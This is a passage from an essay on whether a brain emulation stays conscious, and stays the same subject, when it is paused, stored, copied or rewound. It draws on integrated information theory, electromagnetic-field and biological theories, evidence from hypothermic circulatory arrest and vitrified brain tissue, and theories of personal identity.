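Every memory cell now copies itself, as in the separate machine. If the parts had formed a whole, they would become isolated memories when the clock stopped and form a whole again when it restarted.

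This matters only if the device was already conscious. Tononi and Koch accept that a *neuromorphic* chip, whose physical parts influence one another as neurons do, might one day approach our level of consciousness. The table applies IIT to both kinds of hardware.

| | Ordinary computer running an emulation | Neuromorphic chip |
|---|---|---|
| Running | Next to no experience | Perhaps an experience like the patient's |
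| Halted with the power on | Next to none | Next to none while the parts are locked |
| Stored as a file | Next to none | Next to none |

A system that has come to rest without anyone locking it is a different case. Barrett and colleagues discuss a grid of connected, inactive logic gates that will stay inactive if left alone. On their reading of IIT, the grid has an experience when someone first assembles it and no further experiences while it remains inactive. It is less clear whether that first experience ends in a moment or lasts as long as the grid does. If it lasts, a neuromorphic brain that settled into a steady state during a stab of pain might stay in pain, like the patient whose state 500 lasts a thousand years, until someone locked its parts.

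### Doubts about Φ

The best evidence for IIT comes from experiments in which researchers send a magnetic pulse into the brain and record the electrical response. In people who are awake, the response spreads widely and differs from place to place. In deep sleep or under anesthesia, it stays local or looks much the same everywhere. Barrett and colleagues regard these results as encouraging, but note that other theories can explain them too, and that the researchers measure only a stand-in for Φ. Nobody has calculated Φ for any real physical system. Φ is not even well defined for a brain, because the formulas require the next state to depend only on the present one, and the usual descriptions of brain activity do not meet that condition.

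Where mathematicians can calculate Φ, the results are sometimes hard to believe. Mayeux (2026), in *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates*, studies rings of N simple units. Each unit's next state is the exclusive-or of its own state and those of its next two neighbors clockwise, so it is on if an odd number of the three are on. For any N of at least 8 that is not a multiple of 3, Mayeux proves that the ring is a whole in IIT's sense. When every unit is on, Φ exceeds 2.6 × 10^7 for a ring of 20 units and 1.8 × 10^46 for a ring of 40. But since

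1 ⊕ 1 ⊕ 1 = 1,

a ring in that state never changes. Forty switches that do nothing, forever, have a Φ vastly greater than that of the four-unit network.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised a similar objection about large inactive grids. Barrett and colleagues reply that a high Φ does not imply a rich conscious life, and that a grid that never changes would at most experience empty space with nothing happening in it. This makes the result less absurd, but a functionalist can still ask why an idle grid should have any experience when a device that remembers its childhood has almost none.

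In 2019, critics raised another objection, the *unfolding argument*. Over a limited time, as Tononi and Koch accept, a network whose signals travel in loops has an equivalent whose signals travel only forward. The two give the same outputs for the same inputs, but the second has a Φ of zero, and Tononi and Koch call such a system a "perfect" zombie. The critics argued that if two systems always act and report alike, no experiment that relies on reports can support a theory on which only one of them is conscious. Functionalists should be careful with this argument, because most of them also want to distinguish a brain from a giant lookup table that behaves like it.

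When critics ask why causal structure should matter more than anything else, defenders of IIT appeal to the unity of experience. But an experience of something need not share that thing's features, as Mogensen argued about continuity. Likewise, a unified experience might not require physical parts that are unified in IIT's sense. At least one other theorist also starts from unity but proposes a quite different physical basis for it.

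### The brain's electromagnetic field

Johnjoe McFadden thinks that neurons and logic gates combine information only over time. By the time the last gate in a program identifies a photograph of Jennifer Aniston, the first gates may already be working on the next photograph, so nothing physical holds all the combined information at a single moment. An electromagnetic field is different because its strength at any point reflects the charges moving all around it. In *Integrating information in the brain's EM field* (2020), McFadden proposes that consciousness is the information in the brain's own field. *Carving Nature at Its Joints* contrasts this physical unity with the causal unity of IIT, which is spread over a chain of events.

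The brain's electromagnetic field comes from ions moving in and out of neurons. McFadden estimates that the disturbance from one firing neuron reaches about 80 micrometers, a range that includes at most about 200 other neurons. When many neurons fire in sync, their fields add up. The combined field can act on voltage-sensitive channels in other neurons and trigger some that are close to firing. McFadden identifies this influence with conscious will. Some other field theorists say the field has no such effects, which makes it hard to see how the field could explain why people report experiences.

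There is good evidence that fields influence neurons. In experiments, artificial fields about as strong as the brain's own have changed firing patterns in whole animals, slices of brain tissue and single cells. McFadden (2025) adds in *Computing with electromagnetic fields rather than binary digits* that while a brain holds something in working memory, the pattern of electric fields is more stable from trial to trial than the set of neurons involved. In an older experiment, monkeys pulled a lever when a red dot disappeared. Slow oscillations in the local field matched what the monkeys perceived, but the firing of neurons in the first two visual areas did not.

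The doctor should take this evidence seriously, because an emulation that ignored the field might compute the wrong spikes. But an emulation can calculate the field's effects, just as it calculates the effects of nitric oxide. The evidence does not show that the field has the experience rather than the neurons that produce it. Neurons that fire in step produce a stronger field, but they also affect their targets more strongly through ordinary synapses. In the simple neuron that loses a tenth of its voltage at each step, two inputs of 0.6 arriving together raise the voltage to 1.2, and the neuron fires. If they arrive five steps apart, the voltage reaches only about 0.95, which is too low for it to fire. Synchrony can therefore matter on a theory based only on neurons, although McFadden sees no obvious reason why it would.

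The appeal to unity also has a problem, because the electromagnetic field cannot connect distant parts of a brain by itself. McFadden points out that the universe has a single electromagnetic field, but argues that it doesn't have a single mind because disturbances in the field fade with distance. The same limit applies within a brain. On McFadden's account, chains of synchronized neurons relay the field's patterns from region to region, which is why cutting the fibers between the hemispheres prevents conscious thoughts from crossing. A functionalist can reply that the connections between neurons, rather than the field, unify consciousness.

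If McFadden is right, experience should end almost as soon as the activity does. Light crosses 15 centimeters in half a nanosecond, so the brain's field retains almost no trace of earlier activity once the charges stop moving. A halted device would still have some static fields, as a magnetic disk does, but McFadden distinguishes fixed patterns, such as a portrait encoded in a sheet of magnets, from the changing field that processes information in a brain. A halted device or a stored file would therefore have no experience like the patient's.

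An ordinary computer would not have one even while running, because engineers design its circuits to keep stray fields from affecting one another. According to *Electromagnetic-field theories of qualia*, McFadden's view seems to imply that even elementary particles have a limited, isolated consciousness, so the computer might still contain some very simple consciousness.

Hardware that uses electromagnetic fields to compute might do better. At the University of Sussex, researchers evolved a reconfigurable chip by repeatedly selecting the versions that best told two tones apart. After 5,000 generations the chip did this efficiently, but some parts it needed were not wired to its inputs or outputs. The researchers concluded that these parts probably worked through electromagnetic coupling. McFadden suggests that engineers could build a hybrid computer whose logic circuits create a shared field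 and respond to it, and that such a machine might be conscious. A pause would switch off its changing field. If technicians restored every charge and current, the circuits would produce the same field again, so the pause would be no more dangerous for the patient than on a functionalist view.

### Living matter

Seth connects consciousness with staying alive. A brain has to keep heart rate, blood sugar and other quantities within safe limits, which it does by constantly predicting the state of the body. On Seth's view, we experience these predictions as moods, emotions and other feelings, and they help to control the body. A functionalist could accept all this and add a simulated body to the emulation, with simulated blood sugar for the brain to regulate. To deny that this emulation would be conscious, Seth has to hold that the regulation must keep something actually alive.

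In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Milinkovic and Aru propose *biological computationalism*, which tries to explain what is special about living tissue without making life itself a requirement. Engineers keep the levels of a digital computer separate, so a programmer can ignore the transistors. In a brain, ion channels, the branches of neurons and rhythms across the whole cortex affect one another so strongly that changing the activity at one scale changes the entire computation. Milinkovic and Aru attribute this coupling to the brain's need to save energy. They conclude that the brain's physical organization is itself the algorithm, not just the means of carrying it out. They allow that a machine made of other materials could be organized in the same way.

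Strong coupling is a reason to expect a very low substitution level, perhaps that of molecules. It does not by itself show that a program working at that level would leave anything out, because a program can also calculate how processes at different scales affect one another. Milinkovic and Aru's objection also depends on the claim that the coupling has to be physical.

These writers differ in how strong a claim they make. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI* defines biological naturalism as the view that a living substrate is *necessary* for consciousness. Seth makes the weaker claim that we should take this possibility seriously. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) goes further and treats metabolism as a requirement that a machine would not meet just by reproducing a biological mechanism. Its case rests partly on the possibility that only agents with something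 at stake can be conscious.

The philosopher Ned Block makes the weaker claim. He points out that in humans, certain functional roles go together with certain biological mechanisms, and we do not know whether consciousness depends on the roles, the mechanisms or both. As possible evidence for the mechanisms, Block cites the comb jellies, which may have been the first animals. At one stage of life, their nervous system is electrical throughout, except where it meets the environment. The animals that seem most likely to be conscious all belong to a different branch, in which neurons signal to one another with chemicals. This suggests that chemical signaling may matter for consciousness, but the two branches differ in many other ways, and chemical signaling may have made it easier for complex brains to evolve.

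Every being that we know to be conscious is alive, so nobody has shown that consciousness can exist without life. This gives much less support to the claim that life is necessary, because all these beings also have DNA and few people think that experience depends on DNA. Life is clearly not enough for consciousness. The cerebellum contains 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, but Tononi and Koch report that people who lose nearly all of it to injury have trouble with movement and speech and do not complain of diminished consciousness. Its neurons metabolize like any others, so something about how neurons are organized must also matter.

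A functionalist will ask what metabolism adds to the organization, and the biochemist Nick Lane has one of the more specific answers. Living cells maintain about 150 millivolts across membranes 5 nanometers thick, a field of 30 million volts per meter. When a cell runs short of food or oxygen, the field weakens, and thousands of proteins in the membrane change at once. Lane thinks that feeling began with this direct physical sensing of the cell's own condition. But a battery gauge also responds physically to a falling charge, and Lane's account does not explain why only the cell's response should feel like something.

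*Life as Plasmas* proposes that a system has causal power of its own only if its material sustains it against decay. Ordinary memory chips make this requirement harder to state, because their refresh circuits sustain the stored charges even while the device is paused. A defender can reply that the chip depends on an outside power supply and does not build or repair itself. Cells do differ from chips in this way, but a patient on life support also depends on outside machinery and is no less conscious. The requirement therefore has to apply to the patient's cells, and the functionalist can ask again why their upkeep should matter when the chip's does not.

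According to *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Bennett and colleagues argue that information processing has no felt quality unless the system could cease to exist, or that "death grounds meaning". Even a device that can be paused and restored from a backup could cease to exist, because technicians could lose or destroy every copy. It would also be very strange if a healthy person stopped feeling pain because a hospital had secretly made a perfect record of their brain and could restore them. If stakes matter, they more likely matter through how the system responds to danger, and a faithful emulation would respond as the patient does.

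If experience requires living processes, an ordinary device has no experience to lose when it stops. For a device made of self-maintaining parts, the effect of a pause would depend on what was stopped. Stopping only its signals would be like silencing neurons in a living brain. Stopping the self-maintenance as well could let the parts decay, and a saved record of the signals would not be enough to restore them.

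### Slicing a computer in two

Functionalists also have something to explain. If running the right computation is enough for experience, they should be able to say how many experiences a machine has. Chris Percy and Andrés Gómez-Emilsson devised the *slicing problem* to show that this is hard.

They imagine a computer that uses pipes instead of wires. A stream of water stands for 1 and an empty pipe for 0. In an "and" gate, two streams collide and fall into a cup that feeds the output pipe, while a single stream shoots past the cup and drains away. Other gates work similarly, and with enough of them the computer can run any program, including the patient's. They also imagine a thin sheet that can slide lengthwise through every pipe and gate, dividing each stream into two thinner ones. A button inserts or removes the sheet. With the sheet in place, two computers run side by side. Dye added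 to one never reaches the other, but both go through the same steps, and the total amount of water is the same as before.

If each running copy has its own experience, pressing the button turns one conscious being into two, and adding more sheets would create more. Pressing it again would leave only one. If experience belongs to the *type* of computation, two identical copies share a single experience and the button changes nothing. But if a valve then sticks in one half, either this tiny difference creates a second conscious being, or a second one appears gradually, or it appears when the difference passes some threshold. It is hard to say what a fraction of a conscious being would be, and a sharp threshold would mean that a trivial change could create a conscious being, as the button does on the first view.

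A functionalist can reply that the sheet makes an important causal difference. Once it is in place, someone can stop one half of the computer and leave the other running normally, which was impossible before, so there are now two systems that respond independently. On this view, making a second conscious being this way is no worse in principle than building a second device, and only seems worse because it is so easy. The reply is reasonable, but it needs a rule for counting computers. If the two halves were already separate computers before the sheet divided them, so were the thirds and the quarters, and a single wide pipe would contain as many computers as there are ways to slice it.

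IIT faces the same problem, since each half keeps the causal structure of the original and so should have the same Φ. Percy and Gómez-Emilsson suggest that field theories may do better. Slicing a field would divide its energy, so each half might have less consciousness than the original, and a complex field might not be divisible into two working copies. But the point about energy requires a reason to think that the amount of energy affects the amount of experience, since an ordinary computer that uses half the power still completes the same calculation.

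The slicing problem is about how many experiences there are and leaves open whether the patient's device has any, but it does affect what stopping the device would mean. Suppose the technicians insert the sheet and shut off the water in one half, leaving its state in place. If each copy has its own experience, they have paused one conscious being while another carries on. If identical computations share one experience, that experience continues uninterrupted, and the stopped half adds no new experience when it later goes through the same steps.

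## Living brains that stopped and restarted

For about fifty years, surgeons have cooled patients until their brains show no electrical activity, shut off the blood supply for perhaps half an hour, and woken them up afterward. Hardly anyone doubts that these patients are conscious when they go home and return to work, which they could not be if a process that had stopped could never be conscious again. How strongly these cases support the view that consciousness can survive a pause depends on how much of the brain actually stops.

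### Cooling the brain until it falls silent

The arteries to the head branch off the aortic arch, the bend in the body's main artery just above the heart. Surgeons often have to stop the circulation completely to repair the arch. A brain at normal temperature suffers lasting damage within minutes without blood, but cooling reduces its need for oxygen, so it can last longer. In *deep hypothermic circulatory arrest*, a heart-lung machine cools the patient's blood, the surgeons turn off the pump and operate, and they then restart the pump and rewarm the patient. The Society of Thoracic Surgeons' *Hypothermic Circulatory Arrest* traces the method's common use in aortic surgery to a 1975 report by Griepp and colleagues.

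As the patient cools, technicians can follow the brain's activity on an electroencephalogram (EEG), which uses electrodes on the scalp to record the combined signals arriving at many neurons. They can also stimulate a nerve and look for the nervous system's response. Stecker, Cheung and colleagues (2001), in *Deep hypothermic circulatory arrest*, did both with 109 patients and noted the temperature behind the nose whenever the EEG or the nerve response changed.

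| Change during cooling | Average temperature |
|---|---|
| Repeating bursts appear in the EEG | 29.6 °C |
| Flat stretches separate the bursts | 24.4 °C |
| The cortex stops responding to the nerve | 21.4 °C |
| The EEG goes flat | 17.8 °C |
| An earlier response, from around the top of the spinal cord, disappears | 17.3 °C |

Patients differed a great deal. Only 60 percent had a flat EEG by the time they reached 18 °C or had been cooling for 30 minutes. The team could be certain of a flat EEG only below 12.5 °C or after more than 50 minutes. *A Systematic Review of How Cardiopulmonary Bypass Parameters Influence Electroencephalogram Signals* gives an even wider range for temperatures in the esophagus, from 7.2 to 23.1 °C. At 20 °C, between 75 and 88 percent of patients still have electrical activity in the brain, according to *Hypothermia during Surgical Treatment of Type A Aortic Dissection*.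 A patient may therefore be recorded as having had "deep hypothermic circulatory arrest" even though the brain was still active when the pump stopped.

*Perioperative electroencephalography in cardiac surgery with hypothermic circulatory arrest* (McDevitt, Gul and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 40 studies and found that researchers often defined electrical silence as activity below 2 microvolts for two or three minutes. Scalp electrodes mainly pick up the cortex, so a few cells, or a structure deep in the brain, could keep firing undetected. The loss of the spinal response at almost the same temperature suggests that the silence extends well below the surface, but it doesn't prove that every neuron has stopped. The large-scale activity of the cortex has clearly stopped, and most neuroscientists consider that activity essential to human consciousness.

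The brain does not simply go through these changes in reverse as it warms. During cooling, the cortex stopped responding to the nerve while it still had some activity of its own. *Changes in electroencephalogram and evoked potentials during rewarming* (2001), which also covers 109 patients, found that these responses came back first, followed by separate bursts and finally continuous activity. These brains seem to start up afresh from whatever structure the cold has left in place, whereas a restored computation carries on from the step at which it stopped.

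### Memory and thinking after arrest

Restarting the brain would be poor evidence of recovery if it left people confused or without their memories. Andrew Percy, Shannon Widman and colleagues looked for such losses in people likely to notice them (*Deep Hypothermic Circulatory Arrest in Patients With High Cognitive Needs*, 2009). They wrote to 45 patients with mentally demanding jobs, and 29 replied. The patients' circulation had stopped for 27.4 minutes on average, and for 54 minutes in the longest case, with no separate blood supply to the brain. Each patient and someone who knew them well, usually a spouse, rated changes since the operation from 1 (much worse) to 5 (much improved), with 3 meaning "not much change". The patients' ratings averaged 3.01, and the other raters' averaged 3.00. Patients whose aortic surgery had not required circulatory arrest gave almost the same answers.

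People who had done badly may have been less likely to return the questionnaire, and a spouse can miss a small decline. Chau, Friedman and colleagues, in *Deep Hypothermic Circulatory Arrest Effectively Preserves Neurocognitive Function*, compared test scores from before and after surgery and found more problems. After the operation, 11 of 29 patients with circulatory arrest (38 percent) had some cognitive deficit, including losses in some kinds of memory, as did 13 of 33 patients without it (39 percent). Patients with longer arrests were no more likely to have deficits. Heart surgery seems to impair memory in some patients whether or not the circulation stops.

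A randomized trial by Vuylsteke, Sharples and colleagues (2011), *Circulatory arrest versus cerebral perfusion during pulmonary endarterectomy surgery (PEACOG)*, provides stronger evidence about interrupting the brain's blood supply. The patients were having surgery to clear the arteries of the lungs. According to HealthDay, 35 of the 74 patients had their circulation stopped for up to 20 minutes at 20 °C, while the other 39 had blood pumped to the brain throughout. Twelve weeks later, the second group did no better on cognitive tests such as connecting numbers in order and learning lists of words. However, many of these brains were probably still electrically active at 20 °C when the blood stopped flowing, so the trial is better evidence about interrupting the blood supply than about interrupting electrical activity.

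The procedure sometimes causes harm. In the studies McDevitt and colleagues reviewed, 0 to 21 percent of patients had neurological problems afterward, ranging from confusion to paralysis. Six studies followed children for longer, and most linked longer electrical silence to poorer development. The estimated safe time in deep hypothermia is only 20 to 30 minutes.

Lack of oxygen explains these ordinary injuries, such as strokes and seizures, much better than the idea that long gaps damage consciousness, which a defender of the continuity requirement might propose. Lack of oxygen injures cells whether or not they are firing. If the gap itself did the damage, we would expect it to affect every patient who went through one, and to affect their experience rather than the use of an arm. The time limit for surgery depends on how long cold tissue survives, so it doesn't apply to a file on a disk.

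### Sleep, anesthesia and accidental cold

Consciousness also seems to lapse in dreamless sleep and under general anesthesia, and everyone accepts that it can come back. These cases show that experience need not be continuous, but they reveal little about whether brain activity must be, because the brain stays active throughout. In deep sleep, cortical neurons alternate between firing and falling silent together, roughly once a second. Anesthetists often use the bispectral index, a score calculated from the EEG that runs from about 100 in someone fully awake to 0 when the recording is flat. The 2026 review of EEG during heart surgery reports a median of 49 in patients at normal temperature and 41 in those under mild to moderate cooling, both well above the score for a flat recording.

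Anesthesia also makes circulatory arrest less like the pause in the Yes Doctor thought experiment. Surgical patients are anesthetized, and very likely unconscious, before the cooling begins, so the pause in brain activity doesn't interrupt a thought or sensation. By contrast, technicians could stop the doctor's device halfway through a sentence or a note. Circulatory arrest is therefore evidence that a brain can be conscious after a gap in its activity, but it provides no evidence about whether a single experience can continue across one.

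People who nearly freeze to death by accident have had no anesthetic. Solé's *Consciousness, brains and the replica problem* (2007) cites case studies in which people spent several hours in severe hypothermia, without a pulse or any brain activity, and recovered with no lasting complications. Solé argues that a new self wakes up after any such shutdown, but does not deny that whoever wakes up is conscious. These cases are less well controlled than surgery, since nobody was monitoring the brain when it stopped. The shutdown probably didn't interrupt an experience either. Stecker and colleagues' temperatures suggest that cold starts to disrupt the cortex at more than 10 degrees above the point where it stops its activity, so a freezing person is likely to drift into unconsciousness first.

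Solé also describes experiments on pigs, in which researchers used deep cooling and organ-preserving fluids to induce a state that met the clinical criteria for brain death. The animals that survived had no detectable neurological or cognitive impairment. As with the human accidents, the evidence of recovery comes only from survivors, so it shows that full recovery is possible but not how often it happens.

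### Tissue turned to glass

Chemistry continues even in a silent brain. The Society of Thoracic Surgeons notes that cooling reduces the body's use of oxygen but never brings it to zero. Someone who thinks consciousness requires an unbroken physical process can therefore argue that the process was chemical and that surgery only slowed it.

To stop the chemistry as well, experimenters have to cool tissue far below freezing. Ordinary freezing destroys many of the connections between neurons, because ice crystals push through the tissue. *Vitrification* avoids this by replacing much of the water with protective chemicals and cooling the tissue so fast that the remaining liquid turns into a glass. The molecules keep the disordered arrangement of a liquid and still vibrate, but they can no longer move past one another, so substances don't diffuse and cells don't metabolize.

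Whole animals have survived this, though only very small ones. In 2015 Vita-More and Barranco reported that the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* kept a learned response after being vitrified and revived. *Extending biostasis to pregnancy*, which one of the original experimenters co-wrote, calls the result a proof of principle and says that nobody has independently replicated it. The response depends on particular circuits among the worm's roughly 300 neurons. If the result is correct, a memory can survive a complete stop in the processes that form and use it.

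Mammalian brain tissue is harder to preserve. *Cryopreservation of rat hippocampal slices by vitrification* (2006) reported the first attempts with slices of mature rat hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory. Ordinary freezing gave extremely poor results, but vitrified slices regained their balance of potassium and sodium. Living cells maintain this balance by pumping potassium in and sodium out, so its return shows that the cells were working, though not that they could signal to one another.

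In *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification*, German, Akdaş and colleagues (2026) cut slices about a third of a millimeter thick from the hippocampus of adult mice. They soaked the slices in increasingly concentrated solutions of protective chemicals, up to 59 grams per 100 milliliters. They then cooled the slices to −196 °C on a copper block standing in liquid nitrogen, stored them for ten minutes to seven days, and rewarmed them at about 80 °C a second. After washing out the chemicals, they compared the slices with fresh ones.

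- *Metabolism.* The vitrified slices used about 24 percent less oxygen than fresh ones. Slices that had soaked in the chemicals without being vitrified used 22 percent less, so the chemicals caused nearly all of the loss.
- *Signaling.* Neurons received spontaneous signals from one another as often as in fresh slices. In one region, though, they needed a stronger current to make them fire.
- *Long-term potentiation.* After a rapid series of electrical pulses, many synapses respond more strongly for an hour or more, a change that neuroscientists regard as a basis of learning. At one type of synapse, responses grew by 38 percent in vitrified slices and 58 percent in fresh ones. At another, they grew by 48 percent in vitrified slices and 25 percent in fresh ones.

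The difference at the first type of synapse was not statistically significant, but with only seven vitrified slices and eight fresh ones, the experiment could easily have missed a real weakening. A briefer kind of strengthening was weaker in vitrified slices than in those that had only soaked in the chemicals, so vitrification itself caused some impairment. The slices also survive for only 10 to 15 hours, so slower damage would not have shown up.

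The long-term potentiation results show that the synapses could still change, but not that memories survived. A test of memory would need something the mouse had learned beforehand, as in the worm experiment. German and colleagues offer indirect evidence that old connections kept their strengths, since the balance between signals that excite neurons and signals that inhibit them was normal after vitrification.

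They also vitrified whole brains inside the skull, pumping the chemicals through the blood vessels and storing the brains at −140 °C for one to eight days. This is much harder than vitrifying slices, because the blood-brain barrier lets water through more easily than the chemicals, so the brain loses water and shrinks. Only one attempt in three produced tissue fit for testing. The team cut that tissue into slices, which again passed signals and showed long-term potentiation. Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston told IFLScience that this was the first recovery of electrical function from a vitrified brain. But the recovery was in slices, and nobody has shown a whole vitrified brain resuming its activity. In BBC Science Focus' *We're closer than ever to bringing back life from cryogenic freezing*, German calls the work "not a demonstration of whole-organism cryostasis". Older reports describe some activity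 returning in cat brains after several years at −20 °C, but those brains had been frozen rather than vitrified, and freezing damages synapses.

Human tissue has also recovered, in the simpler form of organoids, which are tiny clusters of brain cells grown from stem cells. In *Cryopreservation of human cortical organoids using vitrification* (Stokes, Mojica-Perez and colleagues, 2026), rewarmed organoids developed electrical activity similar to that of organoids that had never been vitrified, and preliminary results suggest that they can be stored for more than a year. However, the researchers vitrified the organoids 20 or 35 days into their growth and recorded their activity with electrode arrays at around 90 days, so many of the connections behind that activity probably formed after the pause. The result shows that young tissue can go on growing normally, which is different from an established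 network starting up again.

### How much has to keep going

No single case combines a complete stop with a later return to human consciousness.

| Case | Electrical activity | Chemistry | What returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamless sleep or anesthesia | Continues in a different pattern | Continues | Consciousness and memory |
| Circulatory arrest in deep cold | Stops, in patients who are cold enough | Slows | Consciousness and most or all of memory |
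| Vitrified worms | Stops | Stops | A learned response |
| Vitrified slices of mouse brain | Stops | Stops | Signals between neurons and the ability to strengthen synapses |

Recovery from circulatory arrest refutes one version of the continuity requirement, on which a brain can be conscious only if its cortex has been electrically active without a break. This is compatible with theories that identify consciousness with electrical activity, or with the field it produces, because under those theories consciousness can begin again with new activity.

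A defender can reply that some chemical reactions must continue throughout. The human evidence doesn't rule this out, and neither do the vitrified slices of hippocampus, since nobody has reason to think a slice is conscious. But the defender should explain what the slowed reactions contribute. If they matter because they keep the cells and synapses from falling apart, they preserve structure, much like the circuits that refresh a halted computer's memory, and vitrification preserves structure too. If they matter in some other way, the defender needs to explain how burning a little sugar keeps consciousness possible in a cold, silent brain when perfect preservation would not. It would also be a strange coincidence if the amount of chemistry required were just what a surgical patient has left.

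The living brain also keeps less of its state than the paused device does. A brain at 15 °C retains its wiring and the strengths of its synapses but loses its waking pattern of activity. It is more like the simulated network that NEST's developers rebuilt from a file that left out its spikes. Since people recover consciousness after losing all of that activity, it would be odd if a device that lost nothing could not. This comparison assumes that the device was conscious before the pause. It also leaves open whether an interrupted thought would be felt as one thought, because the surgical patient's thought is lost.

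None of these cases involves a digital device, so they provide no evidence that one could be conscious. In every case, the same cells stayed where they were. The heart-lung machine returned blood to the brain it had come from, and the rewarmed slices contained the neurons that had gone into the nitrogen. Halting the device's clock is a pause of this kind, but no patient, worm or slice of hippocampus has been through anything like having a saved state loaded into a second machine.

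## Whether the same subject resumes

Even if the restarted device is conscious and its experience is just what it would have been without the pause, the patient's third question is still open. That question is whether the subject who finishes the sentence is the one who began it.

People sometimes say after a long illness that a friend is "not the same person", though nobody doubts that the friend still exists. They mean that the friend's character has changed. The patient is asking about what philosophers call numerical identity, meaning whether there is one subject here or two. The answer may depend on what the technicians do:

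1. *Halted and resumed in place.* They stop the clock and later start it again.
2. *Saved and loaded elsewhere.* They save the state, erase the first machine and load the file into a second.
3. *Loaded twice.* They load the same file into two new machines, which run side by side.
4. *Rewound.* They save the state on Monday night and let the device run through Tuesday. On Wednesday morning they overwrite its state with Monday's.

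### What theories of identity imply

Most philosophers writing on personal identity since the early twentieth century think it depends on psychological continuity, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity*. On this view, you are the future being whose beliefs, memories and plans descend from yours in the right way. Memory alone would not be enough, because you existed during last night's dreamless sleep but remember nothing of it. Your beliefs do connect you to that sleeper, because you had most of them while asleep, and having them then caused you to have them now.

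A halted device easily meets this standard, but a file loaded elsewhere meets it only if copying is the right kind of cause, which supporters of the theory disagree about. Sydney Shoemaker thinks a person could move to another body if someone copied all the contents of their brain into it, while Peter Unger thinks they could not.

Loading the file twice raises a harder problem. Both copies inherit everything, but they cannot both be the patient, because one thing cannot be identical to two, and technicians could switch off one copy while the other kept running. Some philosophers reply that two subjects shared the device all along. More add a rule against branching, under which continuity preserves a person only if nobody else has that continuity at the same time. The patient then survives if the technicians load one copy and dies if they load two. If copying counts as continuity, a technician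 could also kill a patient who was awake in another city by starting a copy of the device's current state.

As the encyclopedia words it, this rule considers only rivals who exist at the same time, which leaves a gap when the simulation is rewound. On Tuesday only one person is continuous with Monday's patient, and the same is true on Wednesday, so the rule implies that Monday's patient is identical to both and has lost a day. Yet nothing in Wednesday's mind comes from Tuesday's. If that makes Tuesday's and Wednesday's patients different people, the rule must also count rivals who live one after the other. But then whether the patient survived Monday night would depend on what the technicians did on Wednesday.

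A second group of theories ties identity to the body. If the patient is a living organism, replacing the brain may be like replacing the liver, and the organism might survive with a digital brain. If technicians loaded the brain's file onto another device, the organism would not go with it. For a device without a living body, the nearest equivalent is to tie identity to the hardware, so the patient survives a halt or a rewind but not a transfer to other hardware.

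It is unclear how much of the original hardware has to be kept, because a working computer constantly moves data within its memory. *Uploading* (2014) presents arguments for optimism and pessimism about surviving a transfer into a computer that parallel older arguments about teleportation. An optimist could argue that the patient would survive if technicians replaced one component at a time while the device was running, until all the hardware was new. A pessimist could argue that if neither of two loaded copies is the patient, a single copy shouldn't be either, because running a second machine in another city doesn't change the first.

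Dainton and Bayne argue in *Consciousness as a guide to personal persistence* that identity depends on the continuity of experience itself. The idea is attractive because it is hard to imagine your present experience flowing on without you, even if someone replaced your memories while it did. But streams of consciousness stop in dreamless sleep and under anesthesia, which IEET's *The Stream of Consciousness and Personal Identity* calls the "bridge problem". A strict version of the view implies that you would not survive these interruptions.

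Most defenders therefore require only an unbroken *capacity* for consciousness. A halted device arguably keeps this capacity, since a clock signal is enough to restart it, but a file on a disk does not, because no signal could make the disk conscious. The capacity view separates two kinds of pause that computational functionalists usually treat alike.

A stream of consciousness can also fork. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Would You Survive Brain Twinning?* describes neuroscientist Masataka Watanabe's proposal to connect each half of a living brain to an artificial half. If consciousness spread into the artificial halves, surgeons could detach them and join them to each other, and the original stream would have led into more than one mind. The post compares this to an early embryo splitting into twins. Its answer to whether the embryo survives is "Maybe. Yes, and also no", and it suggests asking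 instead whether what matters has persisted.

That suggestion comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who denies in *Personal identity* (1971) that "would it still be me?" must have a definite answer or that the answer must be very important. He thinks psychological connections, such as memories and intentions, matter instead, and these come in degrees. In *On "The importance of self-identity"* (1971), he claims that a certain kind of "resurrection" without the original body should be thought as good as survival. On this view, loading the file twice would be nothing like death, even if neither copy is strictly the patient. The patient would lose one day's connections if rewound by a day and nearly all connections if rewound by forty years.

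| View | Halted in place | Loaded elsewhere | Loaded twice | Rewound by a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological continuity | Same subject | Same, if copying is the right kind of cause | Neither copy, or two subjects all along | Same with a day lost, or a case of branching |
| Same hardware | Same | Different | Both different | Same, with a day lost |
| Unbroken stream | Different | Different | Both different | Different |
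| Unbroken capacity | Same | Probably different | Probably both different | Unclear, since the technicians overwrite the state |
| Parfit | What matters survives | What matters survives | What matters survives twice | Nearly all of what matters survives |

Parfit's view gives the patient the least to worry about, but it is hard to accept. Someone who expects torture tomorrow wants to know whether they will be the one who feels it, and "to a large degree" is a strange answer. Still, the view sensibly implies that if the technicians plan to load two copies and torture one, the patient should dread this, whether or not the rule against branching counts the tortured copy as the patient.

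### Solé's replica problem

Solé defends the strict stream view with an argument about copies. Let brain A produce the conscious experience C, where C includes *whose* experience it is. A perfect replica, A′, running at the same time would produce a separate experience, C′. No measurement could tell the brains apart, so Solé concludes that a brain's physical makeup does not determine whose experience it produces. He calls this the *replica problem*, and extends it as follows:

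1. Technicians build A′ but leave it inactive.
2. They shut down A and put A′ in its place. When they activate A′, it produces C′, because it is only a copy.
3. But the inactive A and the inactive A′ are physically identical, so exchanging them makes no difference.
4. Restarting A itself must therefore also produce C′.

If ∅ stands for a brain with no consciousness, most people expect the sequence

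{A, C} → {A, ∅} → {A, C},

whereas Solé thinks it is

{A, C} → {A, ∅} → {A, C′}.

The old self has vanished, and a new one with the same memories has replaced it.

The argument fails at step 2. Solé showed that C and C′ differ when both brains are running, but here only A′ is. If exchanging the inactive brains makes no difference, A and A′ would produce the *same* subject, which could just as well be C. Someone who holds the ordinary belief that A wakes up as C can use step 3 to conclude that A′ would too. Defenders of bodily continuity will reject step 3 instead. A has carried the patient through decades of life and A′ has not, even if no measurement made today would reveal it. A perfect forgery likewise differs from the original painting in its history.

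Solé also doesn't explain why continuous activity would preserve the same subject. If a brain's physical makeup doesn't determine whose experience it produces, the subject might change from one second to the next even in a brain that never stopped.

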